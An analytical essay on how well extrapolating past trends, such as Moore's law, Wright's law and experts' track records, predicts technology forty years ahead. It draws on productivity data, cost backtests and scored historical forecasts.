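*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) measured how many researchers it took to keep increasing chip density. It treats growth as the number of researchers multiplied by research productivity, which is the growth each researcher produces. Doubling chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. This means research productivity has fallen by about 6.8 percent a year, according to The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017).

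At that rate, an 18-fold difference takes about 42 years. If density doubled every two years, there were 21 doublings in that time, and each needed roughly 15 percent more researchers than the one before. If that pattern held, another forty years of doubling every two years would need more than 15 times as many researchers as today.

Suppose instead that the industry kept its research staff constant. If the first doubling took two years and each later one took 15 percent longer, forty years would bring about ten doublings instead of twenty. Chips would become about a thousand times denser instead of a million times, so a forecast that extended the old trend would be too high by a factor of about a thousand. This calculation ignores physical limits and the possibility that AI systems take over some of the research, which would make the size of the human staff matter less.

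A response to Bloom and colleagues in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* argued that their finding should surprise nobody. Chips had become about 32 million times denser by then, and the writer thought it obvious that going from 32 million to 64 million takes more people than going from one to two. The writer also found it odd to treat exponential growth as the normal case. This seems right, and it weakens the forty-year argument more than it weakens the paper. If steady doubling is an unusual achievement that takes ever more work, a forecaster can't simply assume it for the next forty years, or for batteries.

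### The same forty years elsewhere

The British economist John Kay, in *The future is not what it used to be*, argued that "one extraordinary sector, electronics" had misled people about how fast the world was changing. His best example is crossing the Atlantic. In 1939 people normally went by ocean liner, and by 1969 they could fly across in six hours. In 1999 the service was essentially the same, apart from more comfortable seats.

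What Kay wrote about transport has mostly proved correct. The next table uses the phone comparison for computing and American figures for life expectancy and output per hour. Output per hour, also called labour productivity, is the value of the goods and services people produce in an hour of work, adjusted for inflation.

| Measure | 1985 | 2025 or latest | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculations per second per dollar | 40 | 2 billion | 50 million-fold |
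| Cruising speed of a long-haul airliner | about 560 mph | about 560 mph | almost none |
| Life expectancy at birth, United States | 74.7 years | 79 years | up 6% |
| Output per hour, United States (1985 = 100) | 100 | about 220 | 2.2-fold |

The fastest passenger flights are slower now than in 1985, when Concorde flew at twice the speed of sound. Airlines retired it in 2003 without a successor. The figure for output per hour is slightly below the long-run trend. According to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), output per hour has grown by 2.1 percent a year since 1947, which would give a 2.3-fold increase in forty years.

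The table is somewhat unfair to medicine, because nobody expects lifespans to grow by a factor of fifty million, and a percentage increase in life expectancy doesn't show large changes in who dies young. Worldwide life expectancy rose by about ten years over the same period, and the share of children who die before the age of five has fallen by about 60 percent since 1990. These are enormous benefits, but the improvement is still much slower than a doubling every two years.

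Genome sequencing doesn't fit Kay's division between electronics and everything else. The cost of reading a human genome fell from about $100 million in 2001 to under $1,000, so at least one technology outside electronics kept pace with computing for a while. Even the writer Piero Scaruffi, who thinks people greatly exaggerate the pace of modern change, makes an exception for genetics in *Intelligence is not Artificial* (2018).

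Scaruffi argues that many older technologies also grew exponentially when they were young. By his figures, for which he gives no source, American factories made 11,200 cars in 1903 and 1.5 million in 1916. That is a doubling every 22 months, about as fast as Moore's law. If that rate had continued until 1943, the factories would have been making nearly 40 billion cars a year.

But most of Scaruffi's examples are about adoption. Car sales have to level off once everyone who wants a car has one, while no comparable limit stops chips from improving. The car boom shows that rapid doubling was nothing new and that thirteen years of it can be a poor guide to the next thirty, but it doesn't show that Moore's law must end.

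### Whether the big changes came earlier

Some sceptics go further and argue that ordinary life changed more before computers than after. Kay imagined someone who lived from 1860 to 1960. That person saw cars and aeroplanes replace horses, got electricity at home, and could watch John Kennedy on television in the living room, though nobody had been able to see or hear Abraham Lincoln that way. They might also have lived to 1960 only because smallpox or contaminated water had not killed them. Kay thought internet shopping looked like a minor novelty by comparison.

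Nordmann compared his own life with his grandmother's. He was born in 1956 and had seen the information age, the birth-control pill and the Moon landing, "with little to come of it." She lived from the 1880s to the 1960s and saw the arrival of electric light, cars, aeroplanes, nuclear power, most vaccines and all antibiotics. During her lifetime, child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80 percent.

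The American economist Robert Gordon is the best-known defender of this view. He argues that the inventions that spread between 1870 and 1970, such as electricity and running water, raised living standards more than digital technology has. He once asked his readers whether they would rather keep running water and indoor toilets but give up everything invented since 2002, or keep the latest phones and social networks but have to fetch water from outside. Most people choose the plumbing without hesitating. The comparison is somewhat unfair, though, because it weighs the whole value of plumbing against only ten years of improvements to computers. Most people would also choose all of computing over ten years of improvements to toilets.

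Anecdotes about how much changed in a lifetime have a similar weakness, because the conclusion depends on which inventions people think of. One reader of Nordmann's article agreed with him until he tried to list what had changed since about 1957 and came up with well over a hundred items, including pacemakers, container shipping and satellite navigation. Another reader pointed out that Nordmann had no measure of importance, so his conclusion depended on which inventions he chose.

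Nordmann makes a stronger case against applying Moore's law to other fields, which he called extrapolating an extrapolation. In 2002, people with a brain-computer interface could send 2 bits a minute to a computer, and by 2006 they could send 40, or about five letters. Enthusiasts concluded that communication by thought would be as fast as speech by 2020. Simple projections from these figures don't give that date. If the rate had kept multiplying by 20 every four years, it would have passed ordinary speech by about 2013. If it had kept rising by the same amount each year, it would have reached only about 20 letters a minute by 2020.

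In 2023, two research groups reported implants that turned paralysed people's attempts to speak into text at 62 and 78 words a minute, about half the speed of conversation. The enthusiasts were wrong about 2020, but Nordmann was also too confident in dismissing the whole idea as a "fantastic vision". He thought the concentration needed to send each bit would be the limit, but researchers got around this by decoding attempted speech instead of single choices.

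### Whether the statistics miss the improvement

Productivity figures are a better basis for the sceptics' case than lists of inventions. Kay pointed out that output per hour in the United States and most other developed countries grew less in the 25 years after 1970 than in the 25 years before. He thought that if technology were advancing faster than ever, the effect ought to show up in these figures.

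One reply is that the figures leave out better quality. To measure real output, statisticians have to separate changes in quality from changes in price. If a new laptop costs the same as last year's and is twice as fast, a price index that ignores speed will show no progress. Coyle and Hampton found a large error of this kind in the official American price index they used for chips, which fell by about 5 percent a year between 2005 and 2015, while the cost of CPU computing fell by 19 percent. After 2015 the two fell at almost the same rate, though the cost of GPU computing continued to fall much faster than the index.

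The official figures understate progress in computing, but the effect on the whole economy is much smaller. Nordhaus explains that how much a type of equipment adds to economic welfare depends on its share of all capital as well as on how fast it improves. Computers, software and office equipment made up 0.1 percent of American capital in 1945 and 2.3 percent in 2000. Improving this equipment by 60 percent in a year would have been roughly like improving all capital by 0.06 percent in 1945 and 1.4 percent in 2000.

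Kay also had a good answer to the quality objection. Statisticians have always missed improvements in quality, so this can explain away a slowdown only if they miss more now than they did when antibiotics and television were new. Coyle and Hampton's evidence supports the claim that they missed more for chips in some years, but it is far from enough to show the same for the economy as a whole.

### The computer and the dynamo

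The other reply is that the benefits come late. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The economic historian Paul David (1990) answered that an observer in 1900 could have said the same of the dynamo, an electric generator.

Electric light bulbs were available by 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881, according to History News Network. Yet only 3 percent of American homes had electric lighting in 1899, according to David. Factories were slow to change because their buildings suited steam. One large engine drove every machine through belts, so owners stacked the work on several floors around it. Many at first just replaced the engine with an electric motor and kept the belts, which gained them little. The large gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor, which let them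 arrange the factory around the flow of work. But tearing down a usable building didn't pay, so most waited. Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* dates the effect on productivity to the 1920s, about forty years after the first generating stations.

If computers followed the same path, firms would buy them long before reorganising their work around them, and productivity would rise only after a delay. The later data partly support David. American productivity growth slowed after about 1973 and stayed low for two decades, as Reed College's *Case of the Day* describes. It picked up between 1995 and 2005, and a review that Coyle and Hampton cite concluded that information technology had played a major role. The pickup began about 25 years after the first microprocessor and only five years after David's paper, which is a good result for an argument from a single historical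 analogy.

But the faster growth didn't last. Between 2007 and 2019, output per hour grew by only 1.5 percent a year. Since the end of 2019, it has grown by 2.2 percent a year, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). This could be the start of another delayed benefit, perhaps from AI, but it is hardly above the average since 1947, and seven years that include a pandemic are a short period to judge by. Defenders of the dynamo comparison can always say that the rest of the benefit is still coming, but that claim is very hard to test unless they say when.

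Electricity became about 20 times cheaper relative to wages in the half-century after its introduction. Computing became nearly 2 trillion times cheaper by the same measure in the six decades after the Second World War, a contrast Nordhaus describes as "cheetah-to-snails". Yet computers have not transformed productivity far more than electric motors did, which suggests that falling prices are not what matters most. Coyle and Hampton conclude that firms lack the skills and organisation to use computing power well, and that computing power itself is not what holds productivity back. A forecaster who correctly predicts that computing will be a thousand times cheaper in 2066 would therefore still know rather little about how much more people will produce.

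## Testing trend extrapolation on many technologies

A good test of whether past rates of improvement predict later ones is to apply the same simple rule to dozens of technologies, including dull ones. The history of computing can't show whether they do, because it is a single case and everyone already knows how it went.

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues backtested cost forecasts for 62 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, beer and many industrial chemicals. For each technology, they had 10 to 39 years of annual data on production and inflation-adjusted unit cost. They took each past year in turn, fitted a rule to the data up to that year, and forecast the cost in every later year.

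### Six rules for falling costs

One of the rules, an extension of Moore's law to any technology, is that cost falls by the same percentage every year. Another, Wright's law, is that cost falls by the same percentage each time cumulative production, the total number of units ever made, doubles. Theodore Wright proposed it for aeroplanes in 1936.

| Rule | What cost depends on | How its forecasts did |
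|---|---|---|
| Moore | The date | Close to Wright, but worse at long horizons |
| Wright | Cumulative production | Best overall |
| Lagged Wright | Cumulative production up to the year before | Close to Wright |
| Goddard | The current year's production | Worse at short horizons |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | The current year's production and earlier cumulative production | Worse at long horizons |
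| Nordhaus | The date and cumulative production | Large, erratic errors |

The Nordhaus rule matched past data well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison. This is typical of overfitting, in which a flexible rule fits chance patterns in the old data that don't recur. The problem persists in newer work. In *The need for better statistical testing in data-driven energy technology modeling*, Baumgärtner, Way and colleagues (2024) criticise energy forecasters for overfitting, biased data selection and ad hoc assumptions.

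The other five rules performed about equally well. The study's best-known result, that errors grow by 2.5 percent a year, refers to the square root of the error in the logarithm of cost. In terms of cost itself, a typical forecast was wrong by a factor of about 1.5 after ten years and about 3 after twenty. If errors kept growing this way, a typical forty-year forecast would be wrong by a factor of about 30, though none of the series was long enough to check this.

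The choice of technology affected accuracy about ten times as much as the choice of rule. Beer, sodium, cane sugar and aluminium were among the easiest to forecast.

Many of the technologies that Nagy and colleagues studied improved roughly exponentially, but most did so much more slowly than computers. They therefore disagree with Bill Gates's claim that exponential improvement is rare and that "we've all been spoiled and deeply confused by the IT model" only on the point of rarity. Computing is unusual mainly in how fast it improves, and a forty-year forecast depends most on the rate of improvement.

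### Time or production

Under Moore's law, costs fall as time passes, and under Wright's law, they fall because people produce more. The two laws gave similar forecasts because production in nearly every series grew roughly exponentially. If cumulative production doubles every three years and each doubling cuts cost by 20 percent, cost falls by about 7 percent every year, so a forecaster can do well by extrapolating from time alone.

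*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) repeated the comparison on 51 technologies and found Wright's law only slightly better, even though the test favored it. The test assumed that the forecaster knew how much of each product people would make, which a real forecaster also has to predict.

Over forty years, the difference between Wright's law and Moore's law could matter a great deal. Transistor production in the data grew by about 80 percent a year, which would multiply annual output about 15 billion times over forty years. If Wright's law is correct, costs fall more slowly when production growth slows. Moore's law would predict no change in the rate of decline.

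Rapid growth in production doesn't guarantee rapid progress either. In the same data, cumulative production grew by about 43 percent a year for wind turbines and about 37 percent for solar panels. Yet the cost of turbines fell by less than 4 percent a year, while the cost of panels fell by 11 percent. Lafond and colleagues also point out that nobody has established whether growth in production causes lower costs or the reverse, since people buy more when prices fall.

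### A steady drift with random shocks

A forecast should come with an estimate of how wrong it might be. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derived one from a very simple model. They work with the logarithm of cost, because a quantity that changes by a constant percentage adds the same amount to its logarithm each year. If y is the logarithm of cost, then

y(next year) = y(this year) + drift + shock

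The drift is the same every year, and negative if the technology is getting cheaper. The shock is random, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of K. Shocks are permanent in this model, so if a silicon shortage makes solar panels more expensive this year, next year's change starts from the higher price. Nagy and colleagues instead fitted a line through all the past data. Recent solar prices had been above that line, so their solar forecast began with a sharp drop.

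To forecast h years ahead, we estimate the drift as the average yearly change over the past m years, multiply it by h and add the result to today's value. The forecast can go wrong in two ways:

- **Future shocks.** Each year adds a new shock with variance K². If the shocks are independent, their variances add up to K²h.
- **A wrong drift.** An average of m yearly changes has a variance of K²/m. The forecast repeats the same mistake in each of the h years, which multiplies the variance by h² and gives K²h²/m.

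Together, these give

forecast variance = K²(h + h²/m)

The second term depends on how much history the forecaster has. When the horizon equals the length of the record, the two terms are equal. When the horizon is longer than the record, the error in the estimated drift contributes more than all the future shocks combined.

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies. They based each forecast on only six years of data, which let them make 6,391 forecasts at horizons of up to twenty years. The squared errors grew with the horizon roughly as the formula predicts, but they were about twice as large as predicted.

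They explain this by proposing that shocks are correlated, so a bad year tends to follow another bad year. Setting the parameter for this correlation to 0.63 matched the errors. The match is less impressive than it looks, because they chose the value to produce it, and estimates from the individual series averaged only about 0.25. Still, that one value fitted the errors at nearly all twenty horizons, when it could have fitted only a few.

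They also found that longer records gave better forecasts, at least up to 16 yearly changes, the longest record they could test on a reasonable number of technologies. We should expect this if rates of improvement are fairly stable. So past rates predict later ones over a decade or two, with errors that a forecaster can estimate in advance. But progress tended to be slower than forecast at horizons beyond 11 years.

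### A forty-year forecast

Suppose the logarithm of computers' price-performance has drifted upward by 0.35 a year, a gain of 42 percent a year, or a doubling about every two years. Suppose also that K is 0.2. Over forty years the logarithm rises by 40 × 0.35 = 14, so the central forecast is a gain by a factor of e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million.

With forty years of past data and independent shocks, the variance is 0.2² × (40 + 40²/40) = 3.2, and the standard deviation is about 1.79. A 95 percent range extends 1.96 standard deviations each way, or about 3.5, and e^3.5 is about 33. The range for the gain therefore runs from about 1/33 of the central forecast to about 33 times it. With ten years of data, the variance is 8 and the factor is about 256 instead of 33.

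| Past data | 95% range with independent shocks | 95% range with correlated shocks |
|---|---|---|
| 40 years | 36,000 to 40 million times | 10,000 to 145 million times |
| 10 years | 4,700 to 310 million times | 700 to 2 billion times |

The last column uses Farmer and Lafond's value of 0.63 for the correlation, which raises the factors to about 120 and 1,700. Even if a forecaster knew the drift exactly, independent shocks would still produce a factor of 12.

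An assumed K of 0.2 is also rather optimistic. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster usually do so more erratically, and their fitted line gives a K of about 0.29 for a drift of 0.35. With forty years of data and independent shocks, using this K raises the factor from 33 to about 150.

These ranges are very wide, but with forty years of data even the low end is a gain of at least 10,000 times. Anyone who accepts the model should therefore expect enormous change in computing, so the model supports the modest version of the forty-year argument. It gives less support to forecasts that name a date. At the central rate, a factor of 33 equals ten years of progress, so a forecast of when computers will reach a given capacity could easily be off by a decade.

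The model gives much less support to startling forecasts about other technologies. The next table shows each drift that Farmer and Lafond measured, continued for forty years.

| Technology | Annual fall in cost | How many times cheaper after 40 years |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 39% | 485 million |
| Computer memory (DRAM) | 36% | 66 million |
| Solar panels | 10% | 55 |
| Wind turbines | 4% | 5 |
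| Beer (Japan) | 3% | 3 |
| Aluminium | 2% | 2 |

A 55-fold drop in the cost of a panel would be remarkable. But a forecaster who applied computing's drift of 0.35 to panels would predict a 1.2-million-fold drop, which nothing in the panels' own record supports. Forecasters should use a technology's own record when it has one, and they then have little need for the analogy with computing.

### When the drift itself changes

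All these ranges assume that the drift is constant, but it may change over forty years. In computing, it rose sharply in the 1940s, so a range based on mechanical calculators would have been far too narrow. For processors, it fell after 2005. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) warns that any formula for a technology's cost is likely to fail when the technology changes substantially.

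Farmer and Lafond reply that their data include several such breaks. The breaks increased the errors in the backtest but didn't make the forecasts useless. This is a good answer for horizons of up to twenty years, but their data can hardly test a forty-year forecast. That would take at least 46 years of data, and only one of their 53 series, the one for American milk, is that long.

The milk series also supplies about a fifth of the forecasts at horizons of up to twenty years, because a long series allows many more starting dates than a short one. The results stayed much the same when Farmer and Lafond gave every technology equal weight. But only nine of the series are long enough for even one twenty-year forecast, so evidence is scarce well before the forty-year horizon.

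### Technologies that never enter the data

A price series exists only if people kept making and selling a product and someone kept records. Nagy and colleagues took whatever data they could find but required at least ten years of costs and production with no gaps, which excluded any product abandoned after a few years. Technologies with long records are mostly those that succeeded, so the studies are little help in estimating the chance that a new one will improve at all.

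Farmer and Lafond narrowed the selection further by removing 13 of their 66 technologies because their costs showed no statistically significant fall. These included crude oil, corn and nuclear power. The exclusions are reasonable in a study of how improving technologies improve, but a backtest should use only what a forecaster could have known at the time, and these exclusions relied on later data. In the late 1950s, nuclear power and solar panels were both promising new sources of electricity, and a forecaster would not have known which one to leave out. Solar panels have since become more than 2,000 times cheaper, while the cost of nuclear electricity has risen two- or threefold.

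Farmer and Lafond's results hardly changed when they discarded half of their technologies at random, so the results don't depend on a few unusual cases. But this check can't correct for failures missing from the database. Lafond and colleagues, who used nearly the same data, acknowledge that the data probably has "a strong sample bias" because it comes from published examples of falling costs. Chemicals and metals account for 39 of Farmer and Lafond's 53 series, and many of the chemical series come from a single 1972 book.

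Many startling forecasts are about technologies with hardly any record. The formula doesn't help with these, because a small m makes the variance enormous, and having no past data means dividing by zero. *The structure of technological learning* (2026), which studies machines that use electricity to split water, notes that for new technologies the effect of experience on cost is either impossible to measure or very uncertain. The forecaster then has to use a rate from another technology, which brings back the problem of choosing a reference class.

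### From cost to use

A cost forecast also doesn't predict how people will use the technology. Nagy and colleagues acknowledge that no single number can describe performance, and that a transistor on a modern chip is very different from the separate component of earlier decades. Someone in 1985 could have extrapolated the price of a calculation to 2025 quite accurately without foreseeing that people would use computing for video calls and maps.

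Even if a component becomes cheap, it takes further evidence to show that the product will too. The price of solar electricity depends not only on the price of panels but also on installation, interest rates, sunlight and eventually storage. In recent years, these other costs have fallen more slowly than the price of panels. Farmer and Lafond therefore limit their main forecast to panels, and estimate a chance of about 5 percent that panels will cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

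Adoption seems harder to extrapolate than cost. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) reports that most energy models have underestimated how quickly renewable energy would spread. But simply continuing the trend can overestimate its spread just as badly. Farmer and Lafond calculated that solar energy could supply 20 percent of the world's energy by 2027 if it kept growing at its past rate. They contrasted this with an optimistic International Energy Agency scenario in which solar panels supply 16 percent of electricity in 2050.

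In 2024, solar panels supplied about 7 percent of the world's electricity and a much smaller share of its energy. The extrapolation will therefore be far off, while the agency's figure looks far too low.

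## How long-range technology forecasts have scored

Many long-range forecasts simply state what will happen, without extrapolating from a trend. Examples include forecasts that by 2000 people would be able to hibernate for months, or that businesses everywhere would use computers. No formula gives the likely error of such a statement, so researchers collect old ones and count how many came true. One physicist's book scored 3 percent and a set of military forecasts scored 76 percent, but much of that difference comes from how the researchers chose and graded the forecasts.

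### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

In 1967 the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and his colleague Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which became one of the best-known works of professional forecasting. It lists one hundred technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. John Kay drew on this list when he argued that electronics was exceptional.

Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight judges with backgrounds in industry and universities rate every forecast independently. Muehlhauser (2017), who was then investigating old forecasts for the foundation Open Philanthropy, sets out the scale they used:

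| Rating | Label | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bingo | A remarkable prediction that came true |
| 2 | Okay | A good prediction that came true |
| 3 | Not Yet | It hasn't happened but still might |
| 4 | Oops | Wrong |
| 5 | What? | Wrong, and hard to see why anyone expected it |

A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower. This rule mixes up whether a forecast came true with how impressive it was. If four judges say "Bingo" and four say "Not Yet," the average is 2 and the forecast passes, even though half the judges think it hasn't come true. If seven judges say "Okay" and one says "Not Yet," the average is 2.125 and the forecast fails.

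About 45 of the hundred forecasts passed. The judges gave their best ratings to cheap worldwide communication, the pervasive use of computers in business, satellite broadcasts to people's homes, and multiple uses for lasers. They gave their worst to human hibernation, inexpensive defence against ballistic missiles, and the use of nuclear explosives for mining and excavation. When Albright sorted the list into nine fields, about 80 percent of the forecasts in computers and communication were correct, compared with 50 percent or less in every other field.

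Kahn and Wiener expected to do much better than this. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates on the list. Muehlhauser takes this to mean that they expected 90 to 95 of the forecasts to come true, though he finds that somewhat hard to believe because many of them were so radical. His best evidence for this reading is a second list of 25 less likely innovations, which the book describes as "even money bets, give or take a factor of five," or probabilities between 17 and 83 percent. If everything on the first list was more likely than everything on the second, each of the hundred forecasts had a better than 83 percent chance, and at least 83 should have come true.

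Even if the forecasters thought only 90 of their forecasts were likely, and gave each of those a 65 percent chance, they should have expected nearly 60 successes, more than they got.

Albright argues that forecasts about computing scored better because anyone could see in 1967 that computers were steadily becoming more capable and cheaper. He thinks such trends tend to sustain themselves, because cheaper technology lets more people experiment with it and improve it.

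But the computing forecasts may also have been easier. Many large companies already used computers in 1967, so "pervasive business use" only required that use to spread, while nobody had ever put a person into hibernation. Muehlhauser points out that nobody at the time polled other experts on the same hundred items, so we can't tell how obvious each one seemed. The two explanations overlap, since a steady trend makes a forecast easier.

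### Military forecasts for 2020

A similar gap appears in forecasts about weapons and military equipment. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, extracted 81 forecasts from five sources of the 1990s, nearly all about 2020. The sources were a magazine article, a think-tank report, a book on the future of warfare, a US Army project and a novel by an Army intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists graded the forecasts in their own fields from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). When the scientists disagreed, Kott and Perconti generally used the prevailing grade, but gave special weight to whoever knew the field best.

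A forecast counted as entirely true if, by 2020, anyone in the world had built the system and shown that it worked, offered it for sale, or put it to use, even experimentally. Kott and Perconti defend testing for capability rather than widespread adoption by arguing that what armies deploy depends on wars and politics, which a technology forecaster isn't trying to predict. That's reasonable, but it makes their standard easier to meet than one that requires widespread use.

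The average score was 0.76, with large differences between categories.

| Category | Average score |
|---|---|
| Sensing and collecting information | 0.95 |
| Cyber and electronic warfare | 0.94 |
| Command and control | 0.81 |
| Weapons for targets out of sight | 0.75 |
| Protection | 0.67 |
| Vehicles, aircraft and other platforms | 0.66 |
| Weapons for targets in sight | 0.50 |

The top three categories, which mostly concern information, averaged 0.87 over 38 forecasts. The other four, which mostly concern physical effects, averaged 0.65 over 43. If a score of at least 0.5 counts as a success, 36 of the 38 information forecasts and 30 of the 43 physical ones succeeded. Chance would produce a difference this large about four times in a thousand. When Kott and Perconti required a score above 0.5, the counts fell to 32 and 27, and chance would produce a difference that large about 35 times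 in a thousand. Both calculations assume the forecasts are independent, which is doubtful because several are about drones.

Some of the forecasts also contradict each other. One source expected an electromagnetic gun on a flying gunship, and another said no ground or air platform would have such guns. The sources disagreed about laser weapons too. At most two of these four forecasts can be right, and all four are in the lowest-scoring category. Removing them would raise the physical average from 0.65 to between 0.67 and 0.72, so they explain only a small part of the gap.

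It's hard to say how impressive 0.76 is. Some of the forecasts weren't bold. One, from a book published in 2000, was that a drone would carry a laser designator, which marks targets for guided weapons, but the US Air Force had already fitted one to a Predator drone in 1999. But Kott and Perconti also removed the forecasters' caveats, turning statements that a technology might be available if research went well into statements that it would be available. Cautious forecasters therefore lost marks for claims stronger than the ones they had made.

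### Getting the date right

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) reported a far lower figure in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*. By Kott and Perconti's account, 38 to 39 percent of the forecasts in that study succeeded at horizons of up to ten years, compared with 14 percent at 11 years or more. The two teams counted success differently, so these results don't necessarily contradict the military one.

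Fye and colleagues scored forecasts that named a year for an event. They counted a forecast as correct if the event happened within 30 percent of the forecast's horizon on either side of that year. A forecast made in 1996 for 2020 has a horizon of 24 years, so the event could happen about seven years early or late, from 2013 to 2027. Kott and Perconti required only that the technology exist by 2020. The table applies both rules to that forecast.

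| The technology arrives in | Kott and Perconti's rule | Fye and colleagues' rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Right | Wrong |
| 2016 | Right | Right |
| 2026 | Wrong | Right |
| 2035 | Wrong | Wrong |

Kott and Perconti tested whether a technology existed by a certain date, while Fye and colleagues tested whether the forecaster had the date roughly right. Neither rule is always stricter, but a forecaster who underestimates progress scores much better under the first. For example, the drone with the laser designator passes under Kott and Perconti's rule but would fail under the one Fye and colleagues used.

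The two studies also barely overlap in how far ahead their forecasts looked. Fye and colleagues removed forecasts of more than twenty years as outliers, whereas nearly all the military forecasts looked at least twenty years ahead. The 14 percent therefore doesn't show that forty-year forecasts fail.

The decline in accuracy at longer horizons is still informative, because long-range forecasts failed more often despite being allowed a larger error. The margin grows in proportion to the horizon, so a one-year forecast has to be right to within about four months and a twenty-year forecast to within six years.

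Only two of the nine attributes that Fye and colleagues examined, the horizon and the method, made a statistically significant difference to accuracy. Quantitative forecasts did better than qualitative ones. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) describes a related 2012 report for the US Department of Defense, which also found that measured trends gave better dates than expert opinion. This agrees with the backtests of cost trends, in which simple rules worked fairly well. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than the rest, but their data did not explain why.

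### Nuclear weapons and borders

A study of political forecasts offers a comparison with a much better design. In 1988 and 1997, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked specialists and other well-informed people how likely it was that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about secessions and border changes. The last of these forecasts came due in 2022. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports how they turned out.

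They used the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counting an event as 1 and its absence as 0. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event a 90 percent chance scores (0.9 − 1)², or 0.01, if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. The last column of the table shows roughly what a forecaster would have scored by giving every country the average rate of change, a rate nobody could have known in advance.

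| Questions | Specialists | Other forecasters | Average rate for every country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Becoming a nuclear power | 0.034 | 0.057 | 0.08 |
| Change of borders or secession | 0.097 | 0.092 | 0.13 |

Specialists and other forecasters both beat the average rate on nuclear weapons and borders, but specialist knowledge helped only with nuclear weapons. Errors about borders grew 2.5 times faster than errors about nuclear weapons as the horizon lengthened. A follow-up paper, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, reports how often the 25-year nuclear forecasts ranked a country that became a nuclear power above one that didn't. The specialists' forecasts did so 97 percent of the time, and the other forecasters' 89 percent.

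This is good evidence that some things are predictable 25 years ahead, but Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-changing subjects to give forecasters a reasonable chance. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed nuclear status, and all three already had a bomb or a programme to build one. The samples were also small. Thirteen people took part in 1988, and four of them were specialists.

The 1997 forecasts of nuclear war are more relevant to startling predictions. Specialists on nuclear weapons gave an average chance of 5 percent that someone would use one in combat within ten years, while the other forecasters gave 13 percent. Nobody did, so the specialists scored better over the first 25 years, with 0.01 against 0.06 (lower is better). If nuclear war had broken out by 2007, they would have scored 0.85 and the others 0.73. People who dismiss dramatic events usually score well until one happens,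 so a good record over a quiet period is weak evidence that they were right to be so dismissive.

### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

The sharpest disagreement is about futurists. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy had argued that AI could make this the most important century in history, and critics replied that such predictions have a poor record. He wanted to test this criticism on people who had thought seriously about the future but weren't famous for having been right, so he asked Arb Research to score predictions by the "Big Three" science fiction writers of the mid-twentieth century, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein.

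Arb extracted the predictions from about a third of their nonfiction and none of their fiction. It graded each prediction as correct, incorrect or ambiguous, and rated its difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (no trend to go on). Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* gives these results for horizons of thirty years or more. "Difficult" means a rating of 4 or 5, and the percentages exclude ambiguous predictions.

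| | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous | Share correct | Share correct, difficult predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 48% (10 of 21) |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 58% (14 of 24) |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 6% (1 of 17) |

Asimov's forecasts impressed Karnofsky. In 1964, Asimov wrote that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would use the screens of their phones to study documents and read books. But he also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Karnofsky thought Clarke's forecasts were solid but harder to judge, and Heinlein's were bad. Heinlein contradicted himself on the common cold, predicting in one place that people would still be looking for a cure and in another that medicine would have conquered it.

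Karnofsky calls the overall record "fine," meaning that the three writers did about as well as a reasonably thoughtful person might without putting much work into the task. In Arb's own report, *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, Leech (2022) similarly judges that the writers "weren't great, but weren't terrible either."

The percentages are less certain than they look. If the ambiguous predictions counted as failures, Asimov's score would fall to 35 percent, Clarke's to 40 and Heinlein's to 28. Most of the predictions had no clear date, so their timing can hardly be tested. Arb generally assigned them the average horizon of the same author's dated predictions. If we count only difficult technology predictions with a definite date, Asimov has five right and one wrong, which is too few to establish much.

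### Luu's harsher verdict

The programmer Dan Luu checked the predictions of futurists from a list on Wikipedia and found that they all had poor records. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3 percent on the part of his 1997 book that Luu graded, and the business writer Patrick Dixon scored 10 percent. Other futurists' predictions were too vague to score, or too few had come due.

Luu thinks these people failed because they applied one or two big ideas to everything and knew each subject only superficially. One such idea is that Moore's law is supremely important. Another is that rapid growth of any kind will continue, which he finds throughout Alvin Toffler's *Future Shock* (1970). Toffler listed the top speed of travel as 100 miles an hour in the 1880s, 400 in 1938, 800 by 1958 and 18,000 for astronauts in orbit. He invited readers to imagine the rest, but airliners have hardly become faster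 since 1970.

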